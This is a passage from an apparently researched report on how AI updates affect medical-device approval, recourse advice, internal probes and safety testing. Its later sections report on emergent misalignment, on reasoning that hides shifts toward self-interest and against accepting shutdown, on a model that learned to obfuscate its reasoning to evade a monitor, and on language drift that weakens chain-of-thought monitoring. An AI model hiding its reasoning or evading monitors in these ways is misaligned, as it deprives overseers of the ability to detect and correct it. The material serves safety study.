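Locking a device can't keep the original evidence valid, but that doesn't mean an adaptive device would be safer. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes.

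Monitoring of AI devices after approval is still weak. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss isn't a reportable event. They cite Babic and others, who reviewed 943 reports on AI devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing safety. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

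Software can do part of the monitoring. Afdideh and colleagues built a monitor that compares the measurements of incoming patients with those of earlier ones, and tested it on records from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it detected every switch to the other hospital and raised no false alarms when the patients came from the same one, but with small batches it missed many switches. Because it uses only the patients' measurements, it also would not detect the effect of a new treatment that changed who survives but not heart rates and temperatures on admission.

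### Changes planned in advance

The FDA's main answer to the update problem is the kind of advance plan that Babic and colleagues wanted it to rely on less. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A company submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan has three parts:

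1. The description of modifications lists the changes the company intends to make.
2. The modification protocol describes how the company will develop, test and release each change. As *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, notes, it has to state in advance what results a change must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

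Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device remains safe and effective. Changes outside the plan go through the normal process. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) warns that a plan does not automatically permit autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A plan for the invented stroke program could cover retraining on more brain scans, but not turning the program into a tumour detector. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

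Gilbert and colleagues call this a small shift, if it is one at all. The regulator still decides which changes are acceptable, but does so before the company makes them. This is harder in one respect, because the regulator can't yet examine the new model and has to judge the test instead.

Few companies have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies probably selected devices differently, since Dabek's covers about 265 devices a year, compared with 168 in the other. By either count, most new devices have no plan, so their makers need to go back to the FDA for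 any significant change.

Doctors may not notice an update even when the company announces it. Among the plans that described how users would be told, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, while 33% included a message in the software. Either method is still better than Cursor's practice of using one name for many versions of Composer.

Probably no authorised device learns continuously in use. Afdideh and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI devices on the market are generally locked, and that even a change within an authorised plan requires controlled validation. There may be exceptions, but under such a plan each retrained version must be tested before release, so the device is a series of locked versions. The chat models discussed earlier are even further from approval. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised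 any device based on generative AI.

### One plan in practice

IMVARIA's program Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, from chest scans. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

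Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1 with a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if the lung measurement is missing. The plan required IMVARIA to keep training patients out of the test. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, had to be significantly above 30%, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears, above 80%. The company also had to show with 95% confidence that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points below version 1's.

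IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 passed, although the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients and differed on ten. The published percentages show that version 2 was right about six more patients, so it must have corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. Each version flagged 63 people, so a hospital that counted only positive results would have seen no change.

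The uncertainty in the sensitivity comparison was about 5 points either way. With similar uncertainty, a version that scored 5 points lower than its predecessor might still have passed under the 10-point margin. This matters more for the next update. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write in one place that the plan compares an update with the prior version, and in another that it compares it with the originally authorised version, which will no longer be the same program when version 3 is tested.

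The test patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. The test compares the two versions fairly, but it can't show how well either would do on today's patients and scanners, and the plan can't remove that limit.

### How approved updates can add up to a decline

Suppose a program is 90% accurate, and the regulator accepts any update that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. The company might want such an update because it needs fewer blood tests or runs on cheaper equipment. The first update is 89% accurate and the second is 88% accurate, so both pass. If each later update also loses a point, the program is 80% accurate after ten approvals, even though every update met the rule. If the regulator instead compares every update with the original version, the first still passes, but the second fails because it is 2 points less accurate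 than the original.

Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater with software because companies can change it easily. They ran simulations to see which approval rules prevent it. The simulated programs sorted patients into two classes. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points of sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them.

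In one simulation, the company kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the model before it, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. In a third, each proposal was 4 points better than the approved model on both measures. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity, and the results for specificity were almost the same.

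| Rule | Final, gradual decline | Final, rise and fall | Average over time, fast improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limit the count of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
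| Same comparison, limit the ratio of bad approvals | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, performance fell by about 7 points through bio-creep when each update was compared with the last approved version. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this, but worked badly when the quality of the proposed updates rose and fell. Under that rule, a program that has improved well beyond the original can lose most of its improvement. In the invented example, a program that had climbed from 90% to 95% could drop to 89% in a single update.

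The last two rules in the table therefore require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model doesn't actually meet this standard, even though it passed the test. A bad update can pass by chance, so a company that proposes enough updates will eventually get one approved. Both rules limit how often this happens, but each uses a different measure of frequency.

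The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent dates. In the simulations, the window was 15 rounds and the limit on the count was 0.2. Each new test uses up part of that limit, and the regulator gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. If little of the limit is left, new tests have to be stricter.

The alternative measure tolerates some bad approvals in exchange for proven progress:

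bad approval ratio = bad approvals ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that has also been shown to be better than the previous benchmark. Two bad approvals and three new benchmarks give a ratio of 2 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. The formula counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. A similar ratio is used to limit mistakes in naming benchmarks. For both ratios, the rule controls the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator.

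Both rules kept the program within about a point of its starting level in the first simulation. In the last column, they averaged 1 to 2 points less than comparison with the last version, because good updates take longer to pass stricter tests. Never updating was far worse in that column.

All this assumes a constant patient population. Feng and colleagues also tested the count-based rule on models whose ranking changed over time, so that a proposal could be better than the approved model in one period and worse in another. At the end of the simulation, the rule gave a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a program that was never updated. Part of that gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, but the rule also did worse on average over the whole run, at 68.7% compared with 71.2%. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before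 using the rule. They also suggest that human experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Approving updates when patients change

Feng's 2020 paper covers the harder case where the patient population can shift, even in response to the software, but it assumes that the population shifts only by a limited amount at a time. The software may also make no prediction, for a fixed penalty that reflects burdens such as the doctor's extra time.

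The method runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from one that approves everything to one that never makes a prediction. In each round, the software collects the true outcomes of a new batch of patients and multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets how fast the method learns. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two strategies start with equal weight, their losses are 0.1 and 0.3 in every round, and λ is 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations. The better strategy has 58% of the weight after one round and 96% after ten.

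With suitable settings, the average expected loss can't exceed the loss from making no prediction plus a margin chosen in advance. The guarantee holds even if some of the strategies are reckless, because the method can always shift weight to making no prediction. *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, Feng's conference version of the work, describes this as rescinding approval when no version performs well. The approval rule in an ordinary change control plan doesn't include such a step, although a regulator could ask for one.

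In four simulations, the method with 12 strategies did about as well as the best fixed rule or better, and the best fixed rule differed between simulations. On the intensive care records, Feng simulated a company that retrained its model every three months on the previous two years of data. Approving every retrained model gave an average loss of 0.075 over the decade, while the new method gave about 0.08, roughly where the locked model had started. Approving every model did better because the retrained models happened to be good. Feng considers that approach too risky for actual use, since nobody could have known in advance that they would be.

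The method requires the true outcome for every patient it uses for monitoring, soon enough to act on. Another difficulty in real use is that predictions can change outcomes, as they did for the invented bank's borrowers. If an alarm leads a doctor to save a patient, the record will show that the software predicted a death that did not happen.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, whenever a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification", defined in Article 3(23). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider defined it during the first one and described it in the technical documentation.

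The exception was written with continuous learning in mind. Gilbert and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of the law, which referred to systems that continue to learn after sale and "automatically adapt how functions are carried out". European law can therefore allow a device to retrain itself within limits set beforehand, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of those limits must be. A provider could hardly list every future set of weights, so the description would presumably have to cover the training method, the data and the range of acceptable performance.

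Medical devices also come under the Medical Device Regulation, so makers have to satisfy both that law and the AI Act. Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the American plan. A company could therefore be allowed to make a change under the AI Act but still need a review under the device law.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. Until then, a company that wants to update its diagnostic software in Europe has to look mainly to the Medical Device Regulation, whose text does not mention machine learning, as Gilbert and colleagues noted in 2021.

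## Explanations and internal readings after a model is retrained

Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application, and the lender tells the applicant what to change. By the time the applicant makes the change and reapplies, the lender has retrained the model. The explanation still correctly describes the first decision, but the applicant was using it to predict the second, which will come from different weights.

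### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

Researchers call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse, or a counterfactual explanation. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, define it as

*x*′ = arg min over *z* in *A* of *c*(*x*, *z*), subject to *M*(*z*) = 1

Here *x* describes the applicant now, *z* is a possible new description, and *M* is the current model, which outputs 1 for approval. The function *c* measures how hard it is to get from *x* to *z*, often as the sum of the individual changes. The set *A* contains only changes that a person can make, so it excludes a change of race. The advice is therefore the easiest achievable change that reverses the current model's decision.

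The earlier loan example shows how such advice can fail. One training step moved the linear scorer's weights from (0.6, −0.2) to (0.2, −0.4). Suppose applicant D, described by (0, 1), applied before that step and scored −0.2, below the cutoff of zero. The smallest change to one number that would have gained approval was to raise the first to just over a third, say 0.34, for a score of 0.004. If D does this and reapplies after the update, the score is 0.2 × 0.34 − 0.4 × 1 ≈ −0.33, lower than the original −0.2. The smallest such change is now to lower the second number, which the lender never mentioned.

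Advice like D's is fragile because the search stops as soon as the model approves, which leaves the applicant barely above the cutoff. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, prove that cheaper advice is more likely to fail on average, assuming that updates move the cutoff at random and no more often in one direction than the other. They also work out a simple case in which retraining moves a linear model's cutoff by a distance δ against the applicants, without tilting it. The share of advice that fails is then

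1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice cleared the old cutoff. If the cutoff moves by a tenth of that distance, about 10% of the advice fails. If it moves by the whole distance, 63% fails. The formula assumes that the search for advice has the same chance of ending at every step, which is only a rough description of real software.

### How often the advice fails

Rawal and colleagues measured failures on real data by training a model, generating advice from it, and training a second model of the same type on data that was newer, corrected or from elsewhere. They then counted how much of the advice failed under the second model. The share ranged from none to all. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, two logistic regressions (simple models that turn a weighted sum into a probability) were 94% and 95% accurate, yet 97% or 98% of the advice failed under the second,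 depending on the method used to generate it. With a large neural network on the same records, almost all the advice still worked. On German credit records, where the second data set corrected errors in the first, only 4% to 8% of the advice failed with logistic regression.

Neither accuracy nor model type therefore predicted the changes in explanations. Small samples may partly explain some of the extreme results, since the study's school data covered only 129 students in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait. But the bail records included more than 8,000 cases from each year.

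Upadhyay and colleagues used 2,102 small business loans approved in California between 1989 and 2012. After they retrained a logistic regression on data from a different period, 31% of the advice from one ordinary method still worked, and 16% from another. With a method they had designed to withstand retraining, called ROAR, the figure was 98%. It replaces the original search with

*x*″ = arg min over *z* in *A* of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(*M*_δ(*z*), 1) + λ*c*(*x*, *z*) ]

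where Δ is a set of small changes to the model, *M*_δ is the model after change δ, and ℓ measures how far its output is from approval. The software finds the change in Δ that would hurt the applicant most, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats until the advice settles. The setting λ determines how much the applicant's effort counts.

### What durable advice demands of the applicant

The lender could have given D advice that worked with both sets of weights. The smallest change that would have worked with both was lowering the second number from 1 to just below 0, which is about three times as large as the change the lender recommended.

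The increases are similar on real data. On the German credit records, ROAR raised the share of advice that remained valid from about 54% to 94%, but the average recommended change was three to four times as large. On the small business loans, its changes were about twice as large as those from one ordinary method and slightly smaller than those from the other. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which presents a competing method, reports that ROAR can require changes up to 30 times as large as that method does. With a neural network, ROAR's average recommended change could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the data.

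*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. Kostrzewa and Zięba generated advice once, then tested it against eight kinds of changed model, including models trained with different random starting weights, on resampled data, or with another architecture. The table gives their results for HELOC, a set of 8,291 credit records. The percentages cover only advice that worked on the original model.

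| Method | Advice that survived, averaged over all changes | Average size of the recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (Wachter) | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| ROAR, adapted to neural networks | 92.7% | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, moderate setting | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.37 |

RobX checks whether the model still approves when the applicant's new details vary slightly, and moves unstable advice towards a safely approved case in the training data. BetaRCE trains a group of alternative models and searches for advice that most of them accept. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also uses agreement among plausible retrained models, and directly sets the share of models that must agree.

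Advice that was nearly certain to keep working after the model changed required two to three times as much change from the applicant as the standard method's advice. But APΔS required less change than the standard method, and its advice still worked far more often after the model changed, so some of the fragility comes from a poor search rather than an unavoidable trade-off. ROAR also required about as much change as the standard method here, although 7% of its advice didn't work even before the model changed.

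APΔS did much worse on a set of breast cancer records. It tests its advice against small random changes to the weights, and 94% of the advice survived such changes, but only 11% survived when Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained the network on the same data from different random starting weights. Across the four data sets, the small weight changes altered 0.95% of the model's predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for new starting weights and 4.9% for resampled data. A guarantee that covers small weight changes can be mathematically correct and still give little assurance that advice will survive ordinary retraining.

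### Advice that changes the next model

Applicants can also invalidate the advice by following it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that uses a model to screen software engineers. The model has learned that good programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there. They install tools that post automatically every day. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the next model no longer uses it, and the company rejects the applicants again. Perdomo and colleagues described the same feedback for the bank whose predictions affect defaults.

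In König and colleagues' simulation based on college admissions data, acceptance among people who had followed ordinary advice on how to get accepted fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. The simulation made it easier to change a symptom of ability than a cause, so the result shows how severe the effect can be but doesn't indicate how common it is. Advice that targeted causes, such as earning a relevant degree, still worked after retraining in all their tests.

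Even causal advice isn't guaranteed to remain valid after retraining. In one constructed example, every applicant without a degree whom the model rejects also lacks a trait that the model can't observe. When these applicants earn degrees, degree-holders become less qualified on average. If these applicants make up a fifth of the retraining data, that is enough for the new model to reject everyone with the same profile. Outside events can also invalidate advice while someone is following it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that this can happen to both causal and non-causal advice, and gives the example of a master's degree, which takes years to earn.

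A lender could avoid the problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period and scoring returning applicants with the model it used to produce that advice. It would have to keep the old weights and approve some loans that its newer model predicts will default.

### Probes and feature directions

Engineers and safety researchers rely on a different kind of explanation, which comes from inside the model. As a neural network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose researchers collect the activations *h* for many flattering replies and many candid ones. They can subtract the candid average from the flattering average to get a feature direction *d*, and then read any new reply by calculating

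reading = (*h* · *d*) / |*d*|

where |*d*| is the length of *d*. A probe is a small classifier trained on the same activations. In its simplest form it also multiplies them by a fixed list of numbers and compares the result with a cutoff.

Retraining can make both unreliable. In an invented example, a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for candid ones. The direction from candid to flattering is (2, 0), the readings along it are 3 and 1, and a sensible cutoff is 2. If fine-tuning adds 1.5 to the first activation for every reply, candid replies give a reading of 2.5 and the probe labels them as flattery, although the difference between the two kinds hasn't changed. If fine-tuning instead moves the difference to the second activation, so that flattering replies average (1, 3), both kinds give a reading of 1 and the probe misses all the flattery.

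Directions may survive fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because a fine-tuned model keeps most of its predecessor's internal arrangement, while a model trained from scratch may arrange the same abilities quite differently. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared the weights of small networks after a brief update with those of networks trained from new random starting weights. On two medical data sets, the largest difference in any weight was about 80 to 100 times as big with the new starting weights, even though such networks can make similar predictions.

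The direct evidence on language models is recent, and this report relies on Kaplan's summaries for all but one of the studies. Galichin and colleagues found in 2026 that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, rather than creating new ones. This supports the idea that directions found before fine-tuning transfer to the retrained model, because they would still correspond to features in it. Nghiem and colleagues, also in 2026, tracked how far models moved along trait directions during fine-tuning. Their monitor, built on four kinds of training data, separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly when tested on three other kinds.

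Other methods compare the two versions directly. Parekh's CANARY looks for harmful training data through changes in the model's internal states. Parekh claims that when less than 7.5% of the training data is harmful, nobody could tell from the model's answers. Fierro and Roger compare the models' weights and have preliminary evidence that the difference can reveal harmful training. None of these studies included a null test, so it is hard to tell how large a reading an unimportant change would produce.

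### Side effects of harmful fine-tuning

These monitors exist because training on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on others. In a study Kaplan summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then included claims that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as serving an educational purpose.

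Misalignment caused by fine-tuning is often rare. Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. The subject of the training data also matters. Qwen 2.5 models largely stayed aligned after training on insecure code, but at least one became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Qi and colleagues showed that even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

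### Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan tested whether internal readings and answers agree as harmful training increases. He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Every training set contained 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied, from none to all. He compared the results with a baseline version trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

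Kaplan then asked questions from three sets. The first tested self-interest, for instance whether the model declines access or resources that its task doesn't require. The second tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets had 30 questions each, in six wordings. The third contained 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model labelled the answers as aligned or not. For the internal readings, Kaplan used the code of Nghiem and colleagues.

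| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: fall in aligned self-interest answers, in points | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: same measure | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen, internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful answers to new medical questions | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
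| Qwen, reasoning off: same measure | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until harmful examples made up 90% of the training data. At 75%, Kaplan could rule out a shift of more than about 3 points in its self-interest answers. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers than the baseline. The internal readings had moved steadily throughout. The 4.7-point fall at 25% is too small to distinguish from noise, but the larger falls can be distinguished from it.

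Llama's answers and readings also moved together, though less closely than Kaplan's description suggests. He writes that both were near their full shift at 75%. The power-seeking reading had made 94% of its full shift, but aligned self-interest answers had fallen by 18.6 points out of an eventual 30.6, or 61%. Both figures are quite uncertain, and he trained no Llama versions with shares between zero and 75%.

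A little reasoning hid most of Qwen's shift. In a separate run with the 75% version, self-interest answers fell by about 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before it finished. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with filler text, either rows of dots or one repeated sentence. The fall was then about 15 points, compared with 23 for no reasoning in that run. So the content of the reasoning matters, but having any text before the answer may also hide some of the shift, though only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear.

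Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of the replies Kaplan checked, so the aligned answers were not a cover for bad intentions. One explanation for the 30-point gap is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers when it replies without reasoning. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. Reasoning also pushes every version towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, but that can't account for a gap this large.

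### What the readings can and can't show

In this experiment, the old directions carried over well enough to reveal a change that the usual test had missed, but they were poor at showing what had changed. Training on correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and the harmful content added only about half as much again. Yet the version trained on correct advice gave self-interest answers no worse than the original's. This is the same as the first failure in the invented two-activation layer, where everything shifts and the probe registers a trait. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original could have raised a false alarm.

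Randomness in training adds further error. Two versions trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%, so an error estimate based on the prompts alone would be far too small.

The readings also describe the model before it has reasoned. They matched Qwen's immediate answers fairly well but would have poorly predicted the answers its users saw with reasoning on. Whether the probe worked depends on which answers an engineer wanted to predict.

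Averages, like reasoning, can hide a change. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score hardly moved, but aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. The correct-advice version also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. With reasoning off, its refusal rate was 31 points lower than the original Qwen's, and the drop for the equivalent Llama version was 19 points. Kaplan hadn't planned those comparisons, and they rest on only 35 requests.

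Kaplan also placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt instead of the training data, and the original Qwen's answers stayed aligned. This result seems to conflict with the studies in which stored notes made agents less safe, but he ran the test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden the effects of training.

Kaplan's experiment covered only two small models, which he changed deliberately, and did not test any provider's update. Most of the training mixtures had only one training run. He measured many of the versions on different servers when reasoning was on, which can shift results by about 3 points. The paper is a single-author preprint dated 18 October 2026, too recent to have been replicated. Chua and colleagues had earlier found that a larger Qwen model trained only on harmful data gave misaligned answers with reasoning on. That fits Kaplan's result at 100% harmful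 data but can't show whether reasoning hides the effect of smaller amounts of harmful data in larger models.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to read

Many developers hope to catch misbehaviour by having people or another model read a system's written reasoning, but training can undermine this monitoring in more than one way. In a study by Baker and colleagues that Kaplan cites, researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving, and the model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

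The reasoning may also stop being ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study reinforcement learning in which the model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, however its reasoning is worded. They prove that the wording can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward, whereas fine-tuning on written examples limits how far it can move.

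Researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school maths problems, using reinforcement learning for some runs and worked solutions for others. They cut off the models' reasoning at various points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer from what was left. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

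Sullivan and Koller think the difference depends on how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. With only three models and one data set, other explanations remain possible. The readers were also small, and a stronger monitor might follow reasoning that they could not.

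The drift was also hard to predict. Llama or Gemma models trained with the same reinforcement learning but different random seeds were worse at reading one another than models trained on worked solutions were. A monitor that reads one version reliably may therefore be less reliable on the next, even if the developer repeats the same training.

Sullivan and Koller go further and conclude that developers can't limit the drift without limiting performance. Their proof supports this less strongly than it appears to, because it measures drift over the reasoning and the final answer together. A model that reasoned in plain English and never gave a wrong answer would therefore count as having drifted without limit. They acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, but regard that as language drift too. They did not test the trade-off, but they cite better evidence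 for it from the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

### What to check again after an update

Advice to applicants is the easiest to check. Before installing a new model, a lender can run every outstanding recommendation through it and count how many would no longer lead to approval. This takes little computing and no new data. The lender can then honour the old advice or warn the people affected before they spend a year acting on it.

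To check a probe after retraining, engineers have to collect new replies from the updated model, label them without using the probe, and see whether the old direction and cutoff still separate them by label. If the readings have changed, Kaplan's results suggest comparing them with readings from a version trained the same way on harmless data, and repeating at least some of the training with another random seed. For a model that can reason, engineers also need to test the answers with reasoning on and off, and at any shorter reasoning limit that customers can choose.

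A monitor that checks a model's written reasoning needs test cases written by the retrained model, because old transcripts contain the previous version's wording. Engineers could collect reasoning from tasks where they already know what the model did, and measure how often the monitor is right.

The lender's check can run automatically after every update. The others need labelled examples from the new version, and people can't easily produce those several times a day. A company that retrained as often as Cursor did would probably have to release some versions while relying on probes and monitors it had checked only on earlier versions.

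## What tests of an earlier version show about a later one

When a system has handled thousands of cases correctly, people expect it to handle the next one correctly too. This assumes that the next case will come from the same process as the earlier ones. That process includes the system itself, so an update can break the assumption even if users keep asking the same questions.

Suppose a company tests its medical assistant on 3,000 questions, picked at random from those users ask, finds no dangerous answers, and then retrains the assistant. The tested version's true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 safe answers in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the version it tested fails on at most about 0.1% of questions.

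### How far the guarantee weakens

If the retrained version gives a dangerous answer, either the old version gave the same answer, and so failed too, or the two versions disagree. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate

where the disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two versions give different outputs. If retraining changes 1% of the answers, the new version fails on at most 1.1% of questions. That limit is eleven times as high as the old one, but the company gets it without checking the safety of a single new answer.

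An answer can differ between the first and last versions in a series only if at least one update changed it, so the total disagreement is at most the sum of the disagreement rates for each update. Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow about 33 updates in a week. If each changed 0.1% of the answers (an invented figure), the first and last versions would disagree on at most 3.3%, and the upper limit on failures would rise to 3.4%. After about seven months of such updates, that limit would pass 100% and be useless.

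These limits describe the worst case, in which every changed answer goes from safe to dangerous. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* points out that some changes correct a mistake and others replace one wrong answer with another. In results from Sheng and Lu, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its successor, Qwen3, got 365 of those 1,245 wrong but corrected about 428 of the older model's mistakes. At least 26% of the answers changed, so the limits would have allowed the failure rate to rise from 58.5% to about 85%, but it fell to 56.4%.

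The medical assistant has few mistakes to correct, so its bound is loose for other reasons. Many changed answers will be as safe as the ones they replace, just as "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace. The updates may also keep changing the same borderline answers back and forth. If all 33 updates affect the same 0.1% of questions, the first and last versions give different answers to at most 0.1% of questions.

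The bound fails if the right answers change or users start asking different questions. If doctors lower the recommended dose of a drug, an answer that was safe last month becomes dangerous even if the model hasn't been updated. The bound is also an average over all questions. If questions about overdoses make up 0.1% of the total, an update with a disagreement rate of 0.1% could have changed all of those answers.

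### Measuring disagreement without the right answers

A company can find out whether two versions of a system answer differently by running both on the same questions, though it may need a doctor to decide whether an answer is dangerous. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system that uses such comparisons. A developer can set a rule that a new version may change at most 10% of the old one's predictions, and the software can check this rule on data without correct answers attached.

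The measured disagreement rate is still an estimate. If the two versions of the medical assistant disagree on 30 of 3,000 random questions, or 1%, the true rate could be somewhat higher, and so could the old failure rate. To be 95% confident in the total, the company can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each estimate. The upper limits are then about 0.12% for the old failure rate and 1.43% for disagreement, which add up to about 1.55% rather than 1.1%. After 33 updates, comparing the first version directly with the last is better than adding up 33 estimates, but the company must have kept the first version.

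Noise increases the measured disagreement, so even a comparison between two identical versions would weaken the guarantee. The null test reveals this noise, but the company can't simply subtract it. Suppose an old version always gives safe answer A, and a new one gives A half the time and dangerous answer B the other half. Subtracting the noise with the formula used for GPT-3.5's survey answers leaves a disagreement rate of 25%, although the failure rate has risen from zero to 50%.

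For free text, the company also has to decide what counts as a different answer, because two long replies almost never match word for word. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest comparing the type of outcome. Their drift statistic is

*D* = probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)

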